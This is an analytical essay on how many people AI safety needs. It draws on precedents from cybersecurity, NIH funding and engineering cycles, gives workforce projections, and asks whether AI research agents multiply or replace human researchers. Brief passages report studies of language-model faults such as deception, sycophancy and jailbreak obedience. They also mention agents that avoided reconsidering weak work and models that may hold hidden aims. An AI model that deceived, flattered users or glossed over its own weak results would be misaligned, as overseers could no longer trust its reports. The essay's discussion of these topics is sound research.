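In December 2025 ISC2 stopped estimating how many cybersecurity workers were missing. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) explains that respondents now considered a lack of skills a bigger problem than a lack of people. It reports that 59 percent of respondents had critical or significant skills needs in their teams, up from 44 percent a year earlier. This figure doesn't show how many people to train, because a team might meet its need by sending two existing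 employees on a course.

ISC2 does not seem to have published a new estimate of the global workforce gap in 2026 either. In May ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 security professionals about how AI was changing their jobs, and 62 percent did not think AI had reduced the need for basic security skills. In October ISC2 announced a coalition to help employers describe and fill AI security jobs. Its chief executive, Scott Beale, said hiring needs in this area were still uncertain (Infosecurity Magazine, *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*, 2026).

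### Vacancies, beginners and critics

The British government uses a more modest measure, which compares the number of security staff the country needs to add in a year with the number who enter the field. *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2024*, from the technology ministry, DSIT, puts the need at about 11,600 and the entrants in 2023 at 8,100, a shortfall of 3,500, down from 11,200 the year before. The 2025 edition gives a shortfall of about 3,800 for 2024, less than 3 percent of a workforce of 143,000.

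DSIT points out that unmet need from earlier years accumulates. But the total for all three years is only 18,500 people, or 13 percent of the workforce, even assuming that employers never filled or dropped any of the old vacancies.

American job advertisements also suggest far fewer vacancies than the gap implies. Employers posted 244,911 security jobs between January and September 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (2026). Assuming each stayed open for two months, about 54,000 were open at a time. ISC2 estimated the gap for North America that year at 543,000, ten times as many. Some advertisements cover several hires and some jobs are never advertised, but this is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

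The market has since weakened. Postings rose to 320,210 in the same months of 2025, then fell to 235,786 in 2026. The staffing firm CyberSN, which counted them, could not tell whether employers needed fewer people or 2025 was an unusual year. Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026) reports that postings for AI security engineers more than tripled, though only to about 2,400. The weaker market may make it easier for AI labs to recruit experienced security staff from other industries, if the labs are willing to teach them about AI systems.

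Beginners have had trouble entering cybersecurity even when the reported workforce gap was largest. ISC2 wrote of a "concerning shortage of entry points for new talent". Only 3 percent of respondents to its 2024 survey held junior posts, and the share of newcomers aged 39 to 49 had risen from 18 percent in 2022 to 35 percent. Many security staff start in general IT. Applicants often complain that employers advertising junior posts ask for the CISSP, ISC2's best-known certificate, which normally requires five years of paid experience. The number of graduates from British security courses rose by 34 percent just as demand cooled, according to techUK's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2024*.

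Some people in the industry conclude that the shortage is a myth. Helen Patton, a former security chief at Cisco, said "we don't actually have a talent shortage in cybersecurity" in an article from the training company SANS (2025). SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) blamed a lack of skills among existing staff, after 60 percent of organizations in its survey said their teams lacked the right skills. SANS sells courses to existing staff, so it benefits if employers believe that skills are the problem. ISC2 sells certificates to newcomers as well, so it stood to benefit if people believed there was a shortage of workers.

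Defenders of the gap can reply that an organization may need more protection than it is willing to buy. In Europe, 56 percent of the professionals surveyed in ISACA's *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink* (2026) said their teams were understaffed, and 55 percent said they were underfunded. These figures may overstate the shortage, because ISACA is another professional association and employees in most occupations would like more colleagues. Still, a breach also harms customers, who have no say in the security budget, so companies probably employ too few security staff.

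This is a good reason to spend more on security. But a student who reads that the world is short of 4.8 million people will expect to find a job, and the gap is not evidence that there is one. AI safety has the same problem, since the world may need many times as many researchers as employers are about to hire. Interviewers can separate need from planned hiring by asking employers how many people they would like, how many posts they have money for, and how many of those posts a beginner could fill.

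### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003 the US Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, from about $13.6 billion to $27 billion. Universities built laboratories and took on more doctoral students and postdocs (temporary researchers with doctorates). The budget then stopped growing, and over the next ten years inflation and a budget cut reduced what the NIH could buy by roughly a fifth. The share of grant applications that succeeded fell from about 30 percent to 17 percent.

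American universities awarded about 8,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences in 2010, up from fewer than 6,000 in 2003. Many of the extra graduates had started when money was plentiful, but a biomedical doctorate takes five or six years, and funding had become scarcer by the time they finished.

An invented field shows why the end of growth hurts so much. It has 1,000 laboratories, each of which produces one new PhD every two years, and 3 percent of laboratory heads retire each year. The budget grows by 15 percent a year, about the rate of the NIH doubling, and the number of laboratories grows with it:

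| | During the growth | After it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| New PhDs a year | 500 | 1,000 |
| New laboratories a year | 150 | 0 |
| Retirements a year | 30 | 60 |
| Openings to lead a laboratory | 180 | 60 |
| Openings per 100 new PhDs | 36 | 6 |

In this example, the openings disappear even though nobody has cut the budget, because most of them depended on growth, and there are now more laboratories producing PhDs.

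Bruce Alberts and three other senior biologists described the real result in *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (2014). One of them, Harold Varmus, was running the NIH when the doubling began. They argued that the field had wrongly assumed rapid growth would never end, and was training more scientists than universities, government and industry had suitable jobs for. Competition for grants took up scientists' time and discouraged risky ideas. Laboratories had little reason to train fewer people, because students and postdocs did much of the research and cost less than permanent staff.

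They recommended more predictable budgets, a gradual reduction in the number of doctoral students, better pay for postdocs, and more permanent jobs for scientists who do not run a laboratory. Higher pay would help postdocs and also make laboratories think harder about how many they need.

An NIH working group found in 2012 that few biomedical PhDs were unemployed despite the surplus, but that the share in tenured or tenure-track university posts had fallen from about 34 percent in 1993 to 26 percent. Many of the others worked in companies, in government or outside research. Likewise, a fellowship is not entirely wasted if the fellow leaves AI safety for a software job, though a donor who paid to train a safety researcher may disagree.

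Fellowships can produce trainees much faster than biomedical laboratories. A mentor who takes two fellows in each of three rounds trains six people a year, 12 times as many as the laboratory head in the example. If the AI safety workforce stopped growing at 1,100 people and 10 percent left each year, there would be 110 openings a year for 2,000 to 2,500 graduates, or about 18 to 23 graduates per opening. At recent growth rates, there are four to eight graduates per opening.

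### Freeman's cycle of shortage and surplus

A field can swing between too few and too many people even when its funding is steady. The economist Richard Freeman showed how in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). When starting salaries are high, more students choose engineering. Four years later, their large graduating class pushes salaries down, so fewer students enrol, and four years after that employers are short of engineers again.

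In this example, 1,000 engineers graduate each year and start on $100,000. Demand then jumps, so that employers would hire 1,360 at that salary. Every $1,000 on the starting salary makes employers hire ten fewer graduates and attracts eight more students. The market would balance at $120,000, with 1,160 graduates a year, but it takes a long time to get there:

| Years | Graduates a year | Starting salary | Compared with 1,160 | Students who enrol each year |
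|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 1,000 | $136,000 | 160 too few | 1,288 |
| 4–7 | 1,288 | $107,000 | 128 too many | 1,058 |
| 8–11 | 1,058 | $130,000 | 102 too few | 1,242 |
| 12–15 | 1,242 | $112,000 | 82 too many | 1,094 |

Demand changes only once, at the start, and students cause all the later swings by assuming that today's salary will last. Each swing is 0.8 times the size of the one before. If a salary rise attracted more students than it removed jobs, the swings would grow.

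Freeman found that his model fitted American data on engineers well, but later economists doubted that students were so shortsighted. Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen, in *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004), found that students responded strongly to career prospects and seemed to look ahead when judging them. They attribute most of the ups and downs to unexpected changes in demand, such as cuts in defence research. The petroleum engineers who graduated after the oil price fell could fit either explanation. Under both, this year's vacancies are a poor reason to expand a four-year course.

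A full cycle lasts twice as long as training, so its length in AI safety would depend on the job. If a newcomer needs a year to go from a first course to the end of a fellowship, the cycle would take about two years, and programmes can correct a mistake on that scale fairly easily. Research leads need perhaps six years of training, so their cycle would take about 12. A funder that responds to today's shortage of leads by training beginners will get the benefit in the early 2030s, when the field may need quite different people.

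### How closely these fields resemble AI safety

None of the three is a close match on every point. The sizes and training times here are approximate:

| | Size | Who creates the jobs | Training | Dependence on a few funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | About 5.5 million, without China and India | Almost every large organization | Often several years in IT first | Low |
| US biomedical research | Over 100,000 people with doctorates | Universities with federal grants, and drug companies | Five or six years, then often a postdoc | High |
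| US engineering | Over a million | Companies, many with government contracts | Four years | Moderate |
| AI safety | 1,100 to a few thousand | AI labs, nonprofits and governments | Months for a fellow, about six years for a research lead | High outside the labs |

Cybersecurity is the best precedent for how to read claims of a shortage. In both fields, employers turn away beginners and report staffing needs they have no money to fill, and organizations that sell or run training publish much of the evidence. The comparison is weaker for forecasting. Money for security staff comes from thousands of separate budgets, so no single decision could remove a large part of the demand. Cybersecurity can also recruit from a huge IT workforce, while few experienced people work in jobs closely related to AI safety.

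Biomedical research is the better guide to the risk of a sudden stop in funding. Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, a larger increase than the NIH had in five years. AI safety also depends heavily on that one foundation, and the collapse of FTX showed how quickly a large donor can disappear. But the labs pay their own safety staff, and new laws may create auditing jobs that do not depend on donations. AI safety fellows who do not find a job afterward also lose only months, rather than the decade that biomedical trainees can lose.

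Engineering has the least in common with AI safety as a profession, but the delay Freeman describes applies to any field that trains people for jobs that do not exist yet. In his model, thousands of students separately make the same mistake, whereas in AI safety a handful of funders and programmes decide how many places to offer. Because they read the same reports of shortages, they may all expand at once, which could make the swings worse.

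It also makes the swings easier to prevent. Each year, a dozen large employers could tell fellowships how many junior posts they can fund over the next two years, and programmes could set their intake accordingly. Funders could commit money for those posts before paying for more training places. American universities could not have coordinated like this in 1998, because hundreds of departments admitted students independently and each gained from admitting more.

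## Forecasting how many people will be needed

Employers' hiring plans for the next two years can help a fellowship decide how many people to admit. A research lead takes about six years to train, so a funder who wants more leads has to look further ahead. Forecasters often confuse how many people the field will have with how many it will need. Past growth is a rough guide to the field's future size. The number needed depends on how hard the problems are, how much risk society accepts and when the work has to be finished.

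### Projections to 2030

McAleese's original 2025 count of 620 technical FTEs would reach about 1,600 by 2030 at his fitted growth rate of 21 percent a year (620 × 1.21^5 ≈ 1,608). At 40 percent, the rate implied by his two totals for the whole field, it would reach about 3,300. The rates of 16 and 26 percent in this table are the limits of the likely range for recent technical growth:

| Growth per year | 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
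|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 620 | 970 | 1,300 |
| 21% | 620 | 1,100 | 1,600 |
| 26% | 620 | 1,240 | 2,000 |
| 40% | 620 | 1,700 | 3,300 |

The last row is best treated as an upper limit, because its 40 percent growth rate includes governance staff and organizations that McAleese had overlooked in 2022. Starting from his revised count of 604 changes the forecasts little, but a larger error would matter. If the true count for 2025 was 1,200, the top of one reader's estimate, growth of 21 percent a year would give about 3,100 people by 2030.

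In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS discusses what it would take to reach a much higher target, a field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. That would require annual growth of 33 to 78 percent. At the 25 percent growth rate he gives for researchers already working in the field, it would be only about six times larger after eight years.

McAleese's earlier forecast gives some idea of how wrong such projections can be. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the model he fitted in 2022 predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025. This was 22 percent below his original 2025 count and 20 percent below the revised one, which is reasonably accurate for a simple model.

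Most of the model's error came from its low starting point. Its curve rose by 28 percent a year to reach 484 in 2025, so it must have stood at about 230 in 2022 (484 / 1.28^3), when McAleese had counted 300. Starting from 300, the same growth rate would have given about 630 people by 2025, almost exactly the number he found.

But this doesn't show that the growth rate was right, because he also changed his list. On the 2025 list alone, technical growth since 2022 was only 16 percent a year. One three-year test also can't show whether growth is exponential. A straight line through his counts of 300 and 604 gives about 1,100 people in 2030, a little over half the number that 26 percent annual growth would give.

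### Ratios to the rest of AI research

The number of people needed is harder to estimate, partly because people rarely specify what those workers would need to achieve. *Understanding how hard alignment is* proposes measuring difficulty by how many years humanity would take to build an aligned AGI if it waited until it was more than 95 percent confident that the AGI was aligned. A society that accepted 80 percent confidence would presumably need less work.

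One way to avoid estimating difficulty is to compare the number of safety staff with the number of people making AI more capable. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an early example in 2023 in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a ratio of one to 300, but did not say what the ratio should be. He wanted the best machine learning researchers to work on alignment, and billion-dollar projects as ambitious as the moon landing. OpenAI came closer to setting a target that year, when it promised its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power.

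Aschenbrenner estimates that there are 100,000 machine learning researchers. If one safety researcher were enough for every 30 others, the field would need about 3,300. But his estimate is a guess based on the 30,000 people who attended one conference, and many of them do nothing to advance the most capable systems. If only 10,000 people work on advancing those systems, about 330 safety researchers would be enough at the same ratio, which is fewer than the field already has.

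A ratio also assumes that need grows with the industry. If the number of machine learning researchers rose by 30 percent a year, the 3,300 would become about 12,400 after five years. The assumption is reasonable for work that someone has to repeat for each company or model, such as evaluations, but much less so for research. A reliable way to detect lying by a model, for example, would have to be invented only once, however many engineers the companies hired.

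### Adding up the tasks

A planner can also list the tasks, estimate the labour for each and add up the results, as in the example in which outside evaluation of eight developers takes 48 FTE. Nobody seems to have published such a sum for the whole of AI safety. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a forum essay from March 2026, has one for a problem that engineers have largely solved, which is how to stop steam engines exploding. The numbers are rough estimates by Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model:

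| Work | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing safety valves and ways to control pressure | 1700–1820 | 100–300 |
| Developing thermodynamics, the physics of heat | 1820–1880 | 500–1,200 |
| Testing materials, improving valves and writing safety codes | 1850–1900 | 2,000–8,000 |
| Inspecting boilers | 1855–1900 | 10,000–20,000 |

The essay gives the total as 15,000 to 30,000 person-years. Its estimate for inspectors may be too low, because 500 to 1,500 inspectors over 45 years comes to 22,500 to 67,500 person-years, unless there were far fewer for most of the period.

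Someone who added up the known tasks in 1820 would have included valves and pressure control, but would probably have missed both a new branch of physics and the inspections that made up most of the work. By the essay's figures, the world had done at most 2 percent of the eventual work by then. A planner today can estimate the staff needed for audits or security, but not for problems nobody has noticed yet, so a sum of known tasks is more useful as a minimum than as a forecast.

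### Comparing AI safety with other projects

The essay's main method is analogy. It uses a chart by Chris Olah of Anthropic that shows how hard AI safety might turn out to be, on a scale from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, to impossible. P versus NP is the unsolved mathematical question of whether every problem whose answer is quick to check is also quick to solve.

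The essay estimates that rocketry took 3.3 to 3.7 million person-years up to the end of Apollo, and that people have so far put 3,600 to 27,000 person-years into AI safety, with a middle value of 10,000. After reviewing technical progress, it guesses that 10 to 20 percent of the work in AI safety is done. That would make AI safety harder than steam engine safety but easier than Apollo.

At the middle value, the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, of which 40,000 to 90,000 remain. Finishing in five years would require an average of 8,000 to 18,000 people, several times the technical workforce projected for 2030. A field that starts with 3,000 people, closer to the headcount under the essay's broad definition, and grows by 21 percent a year would take about seven to ten years to finish.

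The essay proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate. Growth of 42 percent would shorten the time by one and a half to three years, to between five and a half and seven and a half years. All these results depend on a guess about progress and on conflicting estimates from AI models, so they are useful mainly for comparing growth rates.

Other analogies give smaller numbers. A commenter on McAleese's post used ChatGPT to estimate that about 3,000 researchers worked on the Human Genome Project and about 2,000 on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, compared with 400,000 people on Apollo and one, Newton, on the law of gravitation. The commenter concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. Another reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

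Analogies with other problems are most reliable when people already know how to do the work. A boiler inspector knew what to look for, so twice as many inspectors could check about twice as many boilers. Mathematicians have spent an estimated 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P versus NP without solving it. The total effort might end up close to the total for steam engine safety, but a funder could not get P versus NP solved sooner by hiring thousands more people, because few are able to help.

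An analogy also has to account for the consequences of mistakes. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* recounts that Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769 and neglected to give it brakes. Steam engineers had two centuries of accidents to learn from. But if the first serious failure of a very capable AI system were irreversible, researchers would have to do the necessary work beforehand.

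Experts disagree about which comparison fits. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argues that alignment could still be as hard as the Apollo program, and that there is little evidence against this. Until researchers narrow the range of possible difficulty, funders can't use an analogy to determine whether the field needs 3,000 people or 300,000.

### Whether more people would help

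Some people doubt that the number of people matters much. A reader of *Two reasons we might be closer to solving alignment* objected that companies don't usually send 10,000 people to solve a difficult technical problem, but send their best people and support them well. A critic of *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* also doubted that money and better machine learning talent would be enough.

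This view is most plausible if controlling AI systems far more capable than people requires a new theory. *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, a post from 2026, claims that most of the safety community works on other things, such as evaluations, policy and monitoring. If so, doubling the field with the same mix of work would add very few people to the central problem. But one reply estimated that a few hundred people work directly on alignment, and argued that incremental improvements to current models also help with later ones.

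Others think time is scarcer than researchers. MIRI still has a small alignment team, but mainly tries to ensure there is enough time to solve the problem. *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* argues that research is so unlikely to make vastly superhuman AI safe in the near future that no plan should depend on it. On this view, a recruit who helps delay such systems may be more useful than another researcher.

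Even if a few exceptional people produce most of the results, recruiting more widely can help find them. In 2022 McAleese found that posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for research, roughly followed Lotka's law. The number of authors with *X* posts was about the number with one post divided by *X*^2.3. For every 80 authors with one post, there were about 16 with two and six with three. If newcomers follow the same pattern, doubling the number of authors also doubles the number of prolific ones.

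That would fail if the best researchers had already joined, but fellowships have probably missed some exceptional people, because they reject most applicants and cannot reliably rank the strongest. The number of posts is a poor measure of importance, since an author can write many posts without solving a problem.

Others think much of the work needs only ordinary competence. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* predicts that AI safety will resemble nuclear or aviation safety, where people add precautions and fix faults until a system is safe enough. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker who funds recruitment and training, argues that workshops and events can change people's careers without being exceptionally good, so a wider range of people could run them.

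In Coefficient's 2023 survey of 329 people working in the field or likely to join it, 60 percent listed a programme or organization that the team had funded among the four main influences on their careers. The survey cannot show what they would have done otherwise, and the team has an interest in the result. The post also quotes a supporter who says many projects need a founder or a few more "great hires", which suggests they need more than ordinary competence.

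Both views can be right about different parts of the problem. Suppose a small team needs five years to make a discovery, however many colleagues it has, and applying the discovery then takes 12,000 person-years of routine work. With 1,000 people, the job takes 17 years (5 + 12,000 / 1,000). With 3,000 it takes nine years, and with 6,000 it takes seven, but it can never take less than five. In this example, the first increase in staff helps a lot, but later ones help much less than a faster discovery would.

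### Training people when time may be short

A larger workforce helps only if it is in place in time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research, which are the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10 to 25 percent a year. If the AI safety field grew at those rates from the end of 2026, it would be 1.1 to 1.25 times its present size by the end of 2027, 2.4 to 7.5 times by the end of 2035 and 6 to 69 times by the end of 2045.

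The date matters even more for a person in training. This table shows how many useful years remain for someone who starts at the end of 2026, if human work stops being useful once AI research is fully automated:

| Person and time needed to become useful | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced recruit, three months | 0.75 | 8.75 | 18.75 |
| Beginner, one year | 0 | 8 | 18 |
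| Future research lead, six years | 0 | 3 | 13 |

Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on short timelines, uses the first case to argue that people should move quickly. Rodriguez reports her reasoning in *We need you — yes, you — to pivot to work on AI safety*: a three-month career change leaves only nine useful months in a year, and waiting another month would waste more than a tenth of them. Zabel thinks most people should try to influence AI companies, work on policy that can change quickly or do research that produces results early.

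A planner who is unsure of the date can average across all three. If their chances are 40, 40 and 20 percent, the experienced recruit can expect about 7.6 useful years, the beginner 6.8 and the future lead 3.8. Long training is worthless to a planner certain of 2027, but it keeps much of its value for one who considers 2035 just as likely. The years may not be equally valuable, since work done shortly before a dangerous system appears could matter far more than work done a decade earlier.

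The table may also underestimate beginners. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* said that many newcomers, including some university students, do useful work in less than a year. Recruiting them could therefore be worthwhile even on very short timelines, though recruiting school pupils probably would not be. But supervising beginners takes time from work that could be finished before the deadline, and that time is lost if a beginner needs 15 months to become useful and the deadline is in 12.

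People who begin long research projects may not have to finish them. A comment on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* discusses starting long-term work now so that AI agents can continue it in a few years, but warns that somebody would have to make sure the agents pursued it. A person who had spent two years on the project might be well placed to do that, even without finishing a six-year apprenticeship.

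Forethought concludes that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines. Funders can do more on longer timelines, because a field can't train enough people to use tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. By the same reasoning, a training programme could give most of its new places to people who will be useful within a year and keep some longer placements for future research leads. Cancelling all the longer placements would be hard to reverse. If a funder stopped training leads in 2027 and started again in 2029, the first new ones would not be ready until 2035.

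## Judging whether AI researchers multiply or replace people

Anyone who starts training now will work alongside AI systems that already do part of a researcher's job. The effect on demand for people depends on which part. This table divides an invented safety project of 100 working days into six steps, and assumes that AI makes three of them ten times faster:

| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI |
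|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | 10 | 10 |
| Designing the experiment | 10 | 1 |
| Writing the code | 35 | 3.5 |
| Running the experiment | 25 | 2.5 |
| Checking the results | 10 | 10 |
| Deciding what to trust | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 37 |

The three faster steps made up 70 percent of the work, but the whole project is only about 2.7 times faster. In general, if AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, then:

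overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Here it gives a speed-up of 1 / (0.3 + 0.07) ≈ 2.7. Even if the three steps took no time, the speed-up would be only 3.3, because the other 30 days would remain.

Real projects may gain less. If running the experiment mostly means waiting for computers, AI won't shorten those 25 days, and the speed-up falls to 1.7. If AI-written code takes twice as long to check, the speed-up is 2.1. A research group can find its own figures by recording the hours it spends on each step for a month, and again six months later.

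### Effects on senior and junior jobs

Suppose that senior researchers choose the questions, check the results and decide what to trust, while juniors do the rest. Without AI, the field completes 100 of these projects a year:

| | Projects a year | Senior days | Junior days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| With AI, same number of projects | 100 | 3,000 | 700 |
| With AI, same total staff time | 270 | 8,100 | 1,890 |
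| With AI that also halves senior work | 200 | 3,000 | 1,400 |

If funders want only the same 100 projects, AI replaces nine in ten juniors. If they spend the savings on more projects, total demand for people returns to its original level at about 270 projects and keeps rising with each project after that. But 270 projects need 2.7 times as many days of work from seniors, and the field can't find that many seniors quickly. With its current seniors, it would still complete 100 projects, more cheaply and with far fewer juniors.

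AI adds much more when it saves senior time. In the last row, the same seniors complete twice as many projects, though juniors still have only a fifth of their old work. A senior researcher who works alone gains the most, because she can finish 100 days of work in 37.

Some of the saved time goes into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude was tasks they would otherwise have skipped (HotNews.ro, *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*). They also estimated that they could hand over at most a fifth of their work completely (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). Anthropic's models have improved a great deal since then.

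The employers that MATS Research interviewed expect AI to shift work from juniors to seniors. Within two to five years, they expect to need fewer juniors for technical work and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. They also said that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors do, because seniors notice and correct badly designed code. Juniors often accept it, and someone has to rewrite it later.

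AI may also change how juniors learn. Anthropic's staff said they now asked Claude questions they used to ask colleagues, and one said less experienced people came for advice less often. This could let each senior supervise more juniors, but the juniors might learn less from them.

Cutting junior posts would eventually worsen the shortage of seniors. In the earlier model of supervision, the senior group grows by 20 percent a year with three juniors per senior. With only one junior per senior it stops growing, because the juniors who become senior only replace the seniors who leave. To restore growth, 30 percent of juniors would have to become senior each year instead of 10 percent. That is possible if AI lets a junior finish three small studies in the time one used to take, choosing the question for each. Nobody seems to have measured whether juniors who work this way develop judgement faster.

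### Two tests of AI researchers

AI systems can already do some safety research well when success is easy to score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a test with ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying jailbreaks. Two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellows programme.

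For each fault, five AI researchers based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method and wrote the code. If another AI system approved the code, the AI researcher trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The five could build on one another's results. A method did not count if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

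For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. They had worked in technical safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each AI researcher cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the people earned $150 an hour. Five AI researchers working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $128, compared with $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The $128 excludes the cost of the computers used for training and the people who built the benchmarks.

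Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. People could not revise an idea after seeing its score, whereas the AI researchers tried roughly 150 methods and were credited with the best one, whose score may have been partly luck. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check for lost abilities, so the AI researchers had little to beat. Researchers at frontier labs, with more time and resources, might have had better ideas. A fairer comparison would give people the same 48 hours and the same access to scores, then test each side's best method on a new benchmark.

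Chen and colleagues also started 30 AI runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the AI chose its own direction. For this kind of problem, an experienced person may no longer be needed to design the method. But people had chosen the faults, selected the benchmarks and written the rules against cheating. Chen and colleagues suggest that in future people should decide what to measure, AI should search for methods and people should refine the most promising ones, which would make people who are good at building evaluations more valuable.

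AI agents did much worse when they had no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting changes in tabular data. Each agent, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models and access to computers for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results as if for a leading conference, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

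The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, although most collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. They failed mainly at judgement. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and left more than half of their money unspent. When AI reviewers criticized their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of reconsidering the research.

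Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the results, and they may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models. For now, the two experiments suggest that AI can greatly speed up the middle steps of a project, but that people still have to choose good questions and recognize when an answer isn't good enough.

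### Is AI research really twice as fast?

The best outside evidence about a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before.

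METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. AI helps staff with their research much more often than it completes projects alone. Even specialists had expected a smaller speed-up, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't equal company-wide gains. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size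 and framing.

If AI made 55 percent of the company's work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the company would progress about twice as fast by the speed-up formula (1 / (0.45 + 0.55 / 12) ≈ 2.0). Employees may also have thought mainly of the tasks that AI does best. Either way, a manager who cut a team to a twelfth of its size because of such a poll would lose most of the team's output.

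The estimate of a doubling is also fragile. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other labs' models. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

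Outsiders also can't see most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the details would help competitors go faster.

Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reaches a much less dramatic conclusion, using data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. He finds that AI systems succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible tasks and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates of this task length are 33 to 41 times longer. He also argues that Anthropic was partly catching up with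 its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

Naam's figures are good evidence that AI can't yet replace researchers on long projects. They are weaker evidence against METR's estimate, because an assistant that is reliable only on short tasks can still save people a lot of time if they give it many such tasks.

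Even an unreliable AI system can help with longer tasks if its mistakes are easy to spot. Suppose it succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person four hours, and the person redoes the failures. If checking takes 15 minutes, each task takes the person an average of two and a quarter hours (0.25 + 0.5 × 4). If checking takes three hours, the average is five hours, which is slower than working without AI.

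METR's estimate may not apply directly to safety research, because METR measured progress in what models can do, which benchmarks often capture. Benchmarks can also measure some safety work, such as making a model more resistant to jailbreaks, but nobody can easily check whether a model has hidden aims. Nonprofits may also gain less from AI than labs do, because Anthropic's staff were using unreleased models that outsiders usually can't get.

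### Should safety depend on automated research?

Labs already plan to use AI for more safety work. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher that can make progress on alignment by March 2028, a goal that dates back to its former Superalignment team. The main argument for using AI this way is that the safety workforce can't grow fast enough. At recent rates, the technical safety workforce takes three to almost five years to double. If models now improve twice as fast as they did a year ago, safety staff have about half as long to study each advance.

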